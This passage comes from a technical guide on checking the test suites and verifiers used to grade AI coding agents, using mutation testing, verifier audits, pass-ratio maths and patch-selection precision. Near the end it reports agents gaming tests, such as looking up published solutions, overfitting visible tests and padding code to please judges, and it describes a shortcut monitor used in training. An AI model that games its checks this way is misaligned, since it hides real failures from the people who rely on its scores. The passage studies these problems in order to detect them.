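The second survivor is an equivalent mutant, meaning it behaves the same as the original code, so it doesn't reveal a gap in the suite. A re-raises the error on the last permitted call and never reaches the extra turn of the loop. A test that killed this mutant would reject correct work. Excluding it, the score is 4 out of 5, and the new test raises it to 5 out of 5. Identifying equivalent mutants takes time, and no program can do it reliably in every case. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code generation benchmark, used mutmut to make 4,008 mutants from 185 Python solutions. It didn't identify the equivalent ones, so it describes its scores as lower bounds.

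A model can respond to surviving mutants itself. In *GEM*, Celik and Mahmoud had models write pytest suites for Python functions, showed them up to ten surviving mutants, and asked for stronger assertions. One round raised an OpenAI Codex model's score on a sample of 100 functions from 73% to 82%. The same step didn't raise any model's score on C++ programs. *GEM* also takes its expected values from the program under test, so it can't catch a bug that is already in the program.

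To check a suite with mutation testing, a team should mutate the reference solution, never the candidate it is judging. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* explains that mutation testing starts from a suite that passes. If the candidate were buggy, the team would first have to exclude the tests that expose the bug.

A bad test can also get a perfect mutation score. A test that fails on every program kills every mutant, so Egashira and colleagues removed tests that failed on the reference program before counting kills. This filter still misses some bad tests. For example, a test that compares the text of `fetcher.py` with the text of A passes on A and kills all six mutants, but it also rejects B, and only step 5 reveals that problem.

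### Why line coverage doesn't replace the mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It is faster to measure than a mutation score, since it needs only one run of the suite, but it doesn't depend on what the tests assert. The earlier example that called the function on a dead server and ignored the outcome has 100% line coverage of candidate A but kills none of the six mutants.

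The replication study tested this connection on more than 100,000 tests that 11 models had written for Java methods with known bugs. Among suites from the same model, the correlations of coverage with mutation score and with the share of real bugs detected were mostly below 0.2. The correlation was stronger across models, reaching 0.82 for branch coverage and mutation score, although that figure is based on 13 data points. Coverage may therefore help a team choose a model, but it is little help in deciding which of that model's suites to trust, beyond showing which lines no test reaches.

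A suite with a good mutation score can still miss most faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined faults in code written by language models and found that suites selected for high statement, branch or mutation scores detected few of them. An overall score can also hide consistent gaps in the tests. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, generated tests for complex Java functions tried a null input in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and scored 0.10 out of 1 for checking the code that handles exceptions. A retry function consists mostly of such code, so its surviving mutants are worth reading closely.

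Real bugs are a useful supplement to mutants. The vendor's blog post describes reverting old bug fixes in a product, one at a time, and running new suites on both the working and the broken version. For one requirement, a suite of twenty scripts and a suite of five both looked professional and passed on the working version, but only one of them caught the restored bug. The comparison covered only two requirements in one product, which is too little to rank methods of writing tests. About half of the fixes the team tried reverting made no visible difference, so someone has to confirm that each bug is really back.

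### Turning a wrong patch into a new test

A wrong patch that passes the suite is better evidence than any mutant, because an agent produced it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected such patches in an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks taken from GitHub. They gathered 1,854 distinct patches from a small model, all of which had passed the tests, and had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol label each one without seeing the tests or the reference.

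A model that called a patch incorrect also had to write a counterexample, a script that exposes the fault. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if both models rejected it and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 484 patches (about 26%) were wrong, and another 37% remained undetermined.

Each confirmed counterexample then became a candidate test. Zhang and colleagues kept it only if it met all of these conditions:

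1. It passes on the original code and on the reference solution.
2. It fails on the wrong patch that it came from.
3. It passes on every other passing patch for the task that they hadn't confirmed as wrong.
4. At least one such patch exists besides the reference.

They then ran the surviving tests on patches from later training runs and deleted a test if it rejected any patch that the two models had not both called incorrect. The remaining 493 tests covered 143 tasks and together caught 264 of the 484 wrong patches.

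The third and fourth conditions protect valid alternatives, but they also limit which tasks get new tests. Another 81 tasks had wrong patches but got no new tests, most often because every passing patch except the reference was wrong, which left no other correct patch to check a test against. The first condition requires a test to pass on the original code, so the test can catch a patch that breaks something old but not one that leaves the new feature half finished. For the retry function, this method could produce a test that `ValueError` still stops the function at once. It couldn't produce the test that catches candidate E, because the original code fails that test too.

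### Finding valid alternatives

Step 5 needs a program like B, and few teams have one ready. The same audit shows how to make one. Both models reviewed the assertions that a repair was supposed to satisfy and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, an agent wrote a witness, meaning a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference in the flagged detail. The agent then ran the tests on it. An assertion that rejected a reasonable witness counted as a fault in the tests.

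For the over-specified suite, the procedure flags the name `_is_last`, so the witness is a correct retry function without that helper, and the test rejects it. The audit found this kind of fault in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models had judged. The witnesses seem to have been otherwise sound, since 98.3% of them passed every test of existing behaviour. Language model fees were at least $1.30 per task.

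People can disagree about whether a witness is a reasonable reading of the task, so two of the researchers checked a sample of 105 items without knowing the audit's verdicts.

| Audit's verdict | Items | What the two people decided |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion may reject correct work | 45 | Both agreed on 33 |
| The assertion is fair | 30 | One disagreed on 3, the other on 1 |
| The passing patch is wrong | 15 | One agreed on 10, the other on 12 |
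| The passing patch is correct | 15 | Each disagreed on 1 |

The two reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on assertions and 0.86 on patches, but both also worked on the study, so outsiders might have agreed less. The audit was more reliable when it cleared an assertion or patch than when it flagged one. Even a counterexample that ran successfully didn't always convince the reviewers, presumably because a patch can change a program's output in a way that a person considers acceptable.

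Reading can also find mismatches that no available program exposes. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that the Qwen team built to decide whether a task's tests match its instructions. The judge is an agent that can open files and run commands in the project, and its verdict comes from a majority vote. Compared with human labels, it reached 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall when given a few worked examples and the reference patch, and 73.5% precision and 76.6% recall with neither.

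If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about one in four of the suites this judge approved did not match the instructions, and it rejected about one in eight of those that did. That is accurate enough to filter a large collection of tasks, as the Qwen team did, but not to be the only check on a suite that will decide whether work is accepted. The judge was much more precise at identifying clear instructions, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 83.1%.

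### Repeating the runs, and checking the checker

A test can leave behind a file, a database row or a changed variable that affects the next test. For example, if two retry tests share a `FakeCall` created at the top of the file, the first uses up the `FakeCall`'s outcomes and the second fails, though it passes when run alone. Step 6 therefore restores the environment before each run and also runs the tests individually or in a different order. Egashira and colleagues ran every suite three times on the reference program and dropped any test whose result changed. According to Sion and April, Meta's TestGen-LLM tool accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, and most of its candidates failed at least one of these filters.

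All six steps assume that the script that reads pytest's results is correct, and that the labels on the known programs are too. Yin and colleagues tested both assumptions before they used any official verifier in *VerifierBench*. Their audit has six checks:

1. **Replay.** The verifier's verdict on each candidate must match the label that the candidate received when the researchers made it.
2. **Repeatability.** The verdict must not change when the run starts again from the same state.
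3. **Provenance.** Every recorded verdict must link to the exact candidate and verifier version behind it.
4. **Consistent labels.** Two candidates that look identical to the verifier can't have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial baselines.** The set of candidates must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing.** When someone alters one check in the verifier, the verdict on at least one candidate must change.

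The audit removed 45 of the 267 initial tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the parser for pytest's output counted skipped tests and tests marked as expected failures as passes, so a candidate could do well on tests that had never run. Another verifier required that the browser show no alert, and it counted a browser that failed to start as meeting that condition. The last one gave opposite verdicts on the same candidate.

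Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified were also removed. Their parser mistook the characters `<-` in pytest's output for a test status and gave full credit when the list of tests was empty, so a patch that did nothing could pass. The other five tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the tasks' own rules about default arguments. These are well-known benchmarks, and most of the faults were in the few lines of code around the tests.

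The fifth and sixth checks examine the set of candidates, and they also work on a small scale. For the retry function, candidate B exposes a verifier that accepts only A. Deleting the checks of the limit changes the verdict on C, and deleting the last-error test changes the verdict on D. Deleting the `TimeoutError` case changes none of the five verdicts, so the evidence that this case works comes from the `OSError` mutant instead. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such alterations, and for the 222 tasks they kept, the candidates detected every one. They note that a verifier and its labels can agree and still both be wrong.

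### When there is no reference solution

Steps 2, 4 and 5 can't be run for a new feature, because nobody has written a correct version yet. The untouched repository, stubs and repeated runs can still be used. *TestJack* advises auditors to state that they have no trusted reference and to rely on the specification and separately written tests instead. Three substitutes for a correct version are common, and each checks something different.

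One is agreement among many candidates. Taherkhani and colleagues run every candidate on every generated test and group the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

score = tests passed × √(number of candidates in the group)

The method takes a solution from the top group as the reference and labels a test valid if that solution passes it. With the seven behavioural checks, A and B form a group that scores 7 × √2, or about 9.9. D scores 6, and C and E score 5 each, so the method picks a correct program.

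Now suppose the test writer had misread `attempts`, so the two checks of the limit expect one call too many. A and B pass five checks and score 5 × √2, about 7.1. C passes all seven and scores 7, so the right group still wins narrowly. If one more agent had made C's mistake, the wrong group would score 9.9, and the method would treat the wrong tests as correct.

Shi and colleagues give a formula for how reliable the assertions must be when the candidate that passes the most suites wins. If *N* is the number of candidates, *M* the number of test suites, *c* their average branch coverage, *q* the chance that any one candidate is correct, and *q′* the desired chance of picking a correct one, each assertion must be right with probability

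p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) × ln(N(1 − q)/(1 − q′)))) / (1 + c)

In one example, there are 16 candidates, each with an even chance of being correct, and coverage and the target are both 90%. With 100 suites, the formula requires the assertions to be right about 68% of the time. With 10 suites, it requires 102%, which is impossible, so it offers no guarantee. The formula also assumes the suites are independent, so it doesn't cover an error that most of the writers share.

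Another substitute is a throwaway solution written only to test the tests. It doesn't have to be elegant or fast. If it passes, the team knows that the suite runs, its imports work, and at least one program can satisfy all the assertions together. This check would catch a test that crashes or contradicts another test. The team can also mutate this solution, and can ask for a second one with a different design, such as recursion in place of a loop, to use as a candidate for step 5.

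Li and colleagues turned this idea into a method called TestHelix. Several agents each write a test suite and a repair independently. A suite must fail on the original program and pass on its own author's repair. It then runs on the other agents' repairs, and any disagreement means a test is too strict or a repair is incomplete. A reviewer that can't see the repairs compares the assertions with the requirement and must cite public evidence for each objection. If several different repairs pass everything, the method searches for an input on which they behave differently, which often reveals something the tests don't cover. For two models, TestHelix increased the share of tasks on which a suite judged all ten programs correctly by about 9 percentage points compared with the models' usual tools.

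A throwaway solution can't show that the tests match the requirement, because the solution and the tests can share the misreading of `attempts` described earlier. Writing the two in separate conversations doesn't rule this out. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of generated programs for industrial controllers, notes this limitation in its own method.

Human review of a sample is the substitute that can catch this, if the reviewer knows what the requirement's author wanted. The reviewer should answer a narrow question rather than the much vaguer one of whether a whole suite looks good. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two people decided whether the task description or the repository determined what a single assertion checks, and they rarely disagreed. The tests most worth reading are those on which candidates' results differ and those that nearly every candidate fails.

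A sample can miss bad tests, however. If a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen tests and finds nothing wrong, almost 10% of the suite could still be bad, at 95% confidence. When every test must pass, even one bad test matters. For a suite as short as the one for `fetch_with_retry`, it is easier to have the person who wrote the criteria read every test.

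## What test errors do to scores, patch selection and training

Even a suite that passes all six steps will give some wrong results. How much these errors matter depends on whether the results are used to compute a score, choose among patches or train a model.

### How useless checks hide a real gain

Suppose a suite has 12 checks, and 6 of them pass whatever the agent does. A team gives the agent new instructions, and the number of passes among the other 6 rises from 2 to 4. On those six checks, the pass ratio goes from 33% to 67%, a gain of 33 points. On the whole suite it goes from 8 out of 12 to 10 out of 12, so the team sees a gain of only 17 points. In general:

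reported gain = real gain × share of checks that can change

Checks that always fail, such as a test for a private helper that no agent would write, dilute the score in the same way.

Five of the seven checks in the `fetch_with_retry` suite pass on the untouched function, so an agent that does nothing scores 71%. The table counts those five separately from the other two.

| Candidate | New behaviour (2 checks) | Existing behaviour (5 checks) | Pass ratio |
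|---|---|---|---|
| E, or the untouched function | 0 | 5 | 71% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 71% |
| D | 2 | 4 | 86% |
| A or B | 2 | 5 | 100% |

C and E get the same pass ratio, although C retries once too often and E never retries. Reporting the two groups separately shows the difference.

Requiring every test to pass removes the dilution, because a check that always passes can't change the verdict. But this rule can't show partial progress. In the first example, the agent fails both before and after the new instructions. A bad test also does more harm under this rule. If one of 12 checks is over-specified, a correct candidate that fails it loses only 8 points of pass ratio, but the stricter rule rejects it. The pass ratio is therefore better for tracking progress, while the stricter rule is better for deciding whether to accept work, provided that someone has checked the tests.

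A pass ratio can also exaggerate a difference. In the earlier example of the misplaced workflow files, a single mistake about the directory caused 14 of the 16 checks to fail.

### Reading the SWE-Skills-Bench results

These effects complicate the main result of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, that skills made almost no difference. Han and colleagues ran each of their 980 tasks with and without a skill, using four combinations of agent and model, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. The average pass ratio was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. In 69.2% of the pairs, the skill changed nothing that the tests could detect. Both runs passed every check in 1,313 pairs and the same incomplete set of checks in 1,398.

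Dilution alone probably doesn't explain such a small average. To shrink a real gain of 5 points to the reported 0.34, about 93% of the checks would have to be unable to change. The tests also registered differences of at least 50 points between the two pass ratios in 240 pairs, but large gains and large losses were about equally common and mostly cancelled out. This reasoning applies only to what the tests were meant to measure, which doesn't include whether skills made the code easier to read.

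The identical pairs are harder to interpret. If both runs passed everything, the skill may have been unnecessary or the tests too easy. If both failed the same checks, the agent may have made the same mistakes twice, or the tests may have checked for something the task didn't require. Running each suite on the untouched repository and on a reference solution would help separate these explanations, but Han and colleagues report neither.

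They also ran each task only once per condition. Two runs without a skill would also differ somewhat, and the published data don't show by how much. With the same model, Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helpful and harmful when the agent software changed. That could be due to a real difference between the two agents or to chance.

Chance also affects how many skills appear to work. Four skills had a statistically significant benefit and two had a significant harm, using a 5% threshold for each skill. Even if no skill had an effect, that threshold would produce up to about five such results among 98 skills. The largest gain and the largest loss are more convincing than the rest because they were consistent across all four setups.

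The gain came from the skill for Viper, a Go library for reading settings. The skill raised the average pass ratio from 59.6% to 77.3% and improved results on nine of the ten tasks. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 without it. When agents wrote their own settings code, it often failed checks that it compiled or that the right setting took precedence.

Some of that code was clearly faulty. In the task that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it lacked required features for reading environment variables, and the pass ratio was 26.7%, compared with 93.3% with the skill. But some tests may also have depended on Viper itself, and those would have failed a correct program that loaded its settings another way. Such a failure would be fair if the task required Viper, but it wouldn't mean that the program behaved wrongly. The published scores aren't broken down by check,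 so they don't show how much of the gain came from better behaviour, but running the tests on a correct hand-written loader would.

The loss came from a skill for asyncio, Python's library for concurrent code. The average pass ratio fell from 83.2% to 66.2%, and eight of the ten tasks got worse. Han and colleagues attribute this to broad guidance that suited the tasks poorly. Misplaced files may have contributed, but the detailed example they give of that problem, the workflow files, comes from a different skill.

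Across all the skills, there were 118 pairs of runs in which the agent scored at least 50 points lower with the skill than without it. In 39 of these pairs, the tests reported missing or misplaced files only in the run with the skill. When a task specifies the path, as the workflow task did, work with misplaced files should fail. But the size of the loss is a poor measure of code quality, since moving the files might recover most of the score.

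### How likely an accepted patch is to be correct

When tests select patches, a team needs to know how many of the accepted ones are correct. This share is called precision. If *b* is the share of patches that are correct before testing, and all the rates are fractions, then

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

The table uses a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%, close to the averages for GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main comparison of *VerifierBench*.

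| Correct before testing | Accepted by the tests | Correct among the accepted | Correct among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 58% | 4% |
| 50% | 36% | 93% | 26% |
| 90% | 61% | 99% | 76% |

As in the earlier comparison of weak and strong agents, the result depends heavily on which agent writes the patches. When few patches are correct, reducing false acceptances helps most. In the first row, halving false acceptances would raise precision from 58% to about 74%, while increasing the TPR to 80% would raise precision only to 62%.

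This illustration uses averages, so it doesn't predict the result for any single task. If a suite rejects every candidate, as many verifiers in *VerifierBench* did, submitting more patches won't help, so a team should check the tests before blaming the agent. Hard tasks probably have both fewer correct patches and worse tests, which would make the first row too optimistic.

### What happens with real patches

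In 2024, Mündler, Müller and colleagues showed in *SWT-Bench* that generated tests could filter repairs to real projects. They had an agent running GPT-4 write both repairs and tests, and kept a repair only if it passed all the tests. Precision more than doubled, to 47.8%, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct repairs.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, shows that the trade-off remains. It collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks and ran agents' tests on all of them. Each task had an average of 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the tests judged every patch correctly, failed on the original program and passed on the reference solution.

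| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more of the wrong patches than any other configuration's in the study, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. The last column is a strict measure because one mistake among more than a hundred patches counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in that column over Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 isn't statistically significant.

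Claude Opus 5's tests accepted at most 14.1% of the wrong patches. This is an upper limit because it is 100% minus the rejection rate, so it includes any runs that crashed, which count as neither rejections nor acceptances. At that limit, an accepted patch would be correct about 83% of the time if half of all patches were correct, and about 34% of the time if a tenth were. The true figures could be somewhat higher, since the tests may have accepted fewer wrong patches.

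These results are probably worse than a typical team would get, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks that were easy to write tests for. The labels can also be questionable, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, though the task description doesn't specify one. The generated tests ignored the order but required an error when the list was empty, which neither the description nor the official tests require.

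Tests can also rank patches instead of accepting or rejecting them. In an experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, choosing at random among 16 patches by the model Qwen3-Coder resolved 39.6% of the problems, and always choosing the best patch would have resolved 65.6%. Choosing with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 49.0%, a little over a third of the possible gain. A model that read each patch without running anything did about as well, at 50.2%.

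A suite may also become less reliable as the agent improves. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that run without errors after a software upgrade but return different results. For example, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one in an old ledger. Tests using typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs in the researchers' own catalogue. Adding one edge case based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only 1% of the correct repairs.

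The researchers then had models write whole programs, and looked at the wrong ones that ran without errors on a typical input. The edge case cut the share of these that the tests accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain, but its mistakes seem to have been harder to catch. So a team that switches to a stronger agent should measure its suite's TNR again, using the new agent's mistakes.

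### What a model learns from wrong verdicts

When test results are used as training rewards, a common method takes the reward for each attempt and subtracts the average reward for all attempts at the same task. Training then makes whatever the model did in that attempt more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one model produced all five candidates for `fetch_with_retry`, and each candidate earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The second row uses the pass ratio as the reward instead. In the fourth row, A is the version with the helper `_is_last`.

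| How the reward is set | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven checks must pass | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Pass ratio on the seven checks | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Search for strings | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Seven checks and the `_is_last` test | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The string search encourages three wrong programs and most strongly discourages B, which is correct. The suite with the `_is_last` test discourages B as much as it does the wrong programs, so the model learns to write the helper. A verifier that rejects everything gives the model nothing to learn from and wastes computing time. The pass ratio gives the right direction for four of the candidates, but it doesn't discourage D, which hides the last error.

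Evidence from programming contests suggests that such mistakes are common in training data. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a well-known collection of problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass give the right answers but are too slow.

One of their examples shows how a slow program can pass tests. The task is to find how many steps to the right a person can take along a row of squares of different heights without climbing. A simple program starts at each square in turn and counts the steps. Each count ends quickly when the heights are random, so the program passes, but with 100,000 squares in descending order, each count runs to the end of the row and the program exceeds the time limit.

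He et al. have a language model write short programs that generate test inputs, because the model can't easily write out an input of 100,000 numbers itself. They have it design some of these generators to make particular wrong or slow solutions fail. They get the expected outputs from programs written by people, and keep a test only when those programs largely agree.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with two sets of tests, one of them from TACO, an older collection with weaker tests. The table gives the share of problems the model solved on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems.

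| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| With TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| With HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With the weaker tests, the model got 1.5 points worse at solving a problem on the first attempt. A difference that small in one small model could be chance, so it is weak evidence that bad tests do harm. The gain of 8.6 points over ten attempts is better evidence that good tests help.

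### Filtering tasks and monitoring behaviour

A developer can also remove tasks with bad tests before training. In June 2026, the Qwen team reported doing this in *The Verification Horizon*, using the model judge described earlier, which checks whether a task's instructions are clear and match its tests. A Qwen-Turbo model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be low quality, so a task that looks too hard may instead have unfair tests.

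Filtering doesn't prevent test gaming, in which a model passes the tests by an unintended route, such as looking up the published solution. The final patch can be correct, so tests that check only the patch can't detect the problem. The Qwen team added a monitor that examined the commands, file accesses and network use in each attempt, and reduced the reward when it found a suspected shortcut. During training, a model reviewed samples of recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team updated the monitor.

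| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it, and it fell by almost 8 points. Anyone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the same monitor that shaped the training also decided which passes counted as clean. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, passes that used it would appear in the first row. An independent review of a sample of the passes in that row would give a better estimate.

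Better tests can also serve as training examples. Lu and colleagues trained a model on records of agents writing tests, selecting the records whose tests best separated correct patches from wrong ones. The model also became better at repairing code, gaining 4.1 to 8.2 points on three benchmarks. Much of this gain may have come from more training data. When they compared two selections of the same size, choosing tests by how well they separated patches added less than one point on each benchmark over choosing them by whether they recognised the reference solution.

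### What to add to the tests

A better pytest suite can fix some of these problems, but other criteria need a different kind of check.

| What the criterion concerns | Example | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that an agent could fit to visible examples | "It makes at most `attempts` calls" | Hidden tests with other values |
| The scope of a change, or a project's conventions | "The patch changes only the fetching code" | A rubric scored by a model |
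| Appearance and interaction | "The error message is easy to notice" | A model that operates the page |
| Maintainability | "Another programmer can extend the code" | Human review |

**Hidden tests** matter most when the agent can run the visible ones while it works. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that passed a model-written test failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The rate was 21.8% for patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% for patches by GPT-4o, both of which are now old models.

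They then let the models revise patches that had failed the visible test. Claude's revisions made 22 more patches pass the visible test, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. In one case, Django was displaying stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The revised patch handled the example in the visible test but failed another case in the hidden one. Even when the model was told only whether the test had passed, without seeing the test itself, more than half of the newly passing patches failed the hidden tests.

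For `fetch_with_retry`, the team could show the agent the tests with three attempts and hide those with one attempt or a `TimeoutError`. The hidden tests must still follow from the criteria, or they will reject correct work. Hiding the tests also means hiding their results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that once a test's result has influenced a patch, the test no longer provides independent evidence about that patch. A team that sends work back because of a hidden test therefore needs a new test for the final decision.

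**Rubrics** are lists of criteria that a model scores by reading the work. In the method that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, an agent first explores the repository and writes items about the scope of the change, the requirements, the integrity of the project and the expected behaviour. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then reads a patch and gives each item a 1 or a 0:

rubric score = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all the weights

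Suppose a rubric for the retry function gives weight 3 to re-raising the last error and weight 1 to leaving other functions alone. A patch that meets only the first criterion scores 3/4, or 0.75. When the researchers used rubrics to choose among the 16 Qwen3-Coder patches, they resolved 54.2% of the problems, about 5 percentage points more than with generated tests.

Rubrics can be over-specified too. The researchers looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, often because the patch had missed an edge case or the root cause of a bug, and the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix. These classifications come from a model and cover only 100 tasks, but they suggest that a person should review patches with low rubric scores instead of rejecting them automatically.

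For web pages, the Qwen team compared judges that scored code or screenshots with one that scored a recording of the page in use. To make the recording, a model planned a series of clicks and other actions, and a browser carried them out. When the team used the code or screenshot judges as rewards, the model being trained learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score, but this didn't happen with the judge that used recordings.

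The team's results also show why a model's score for a single page should be treated with caution. The team's rubric judge, which worked from code and screenshots, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Errors on single pages can average out over hundreds of tasks, but not when someone is deciding whether to accept one page.

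**Human review** is the best check of maintainability, which depends on how other people will read and change the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that agents often wrote code that worked correctly but that people couldn't use without changes. Common reasons were missing tests, poor formatting and low general code quality. Current agents may leave less to fix, but code with these problems would still pass a suite that only runs it.

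Automatic tools can check formatting, so a reviewer does better to focus on whether the code duplicates existing code in the project or whether its design will make the next change harder. The reviewer should also get the verifier's list of unchecked criteria, such as the requirement to wait "sensibly" between attempts.
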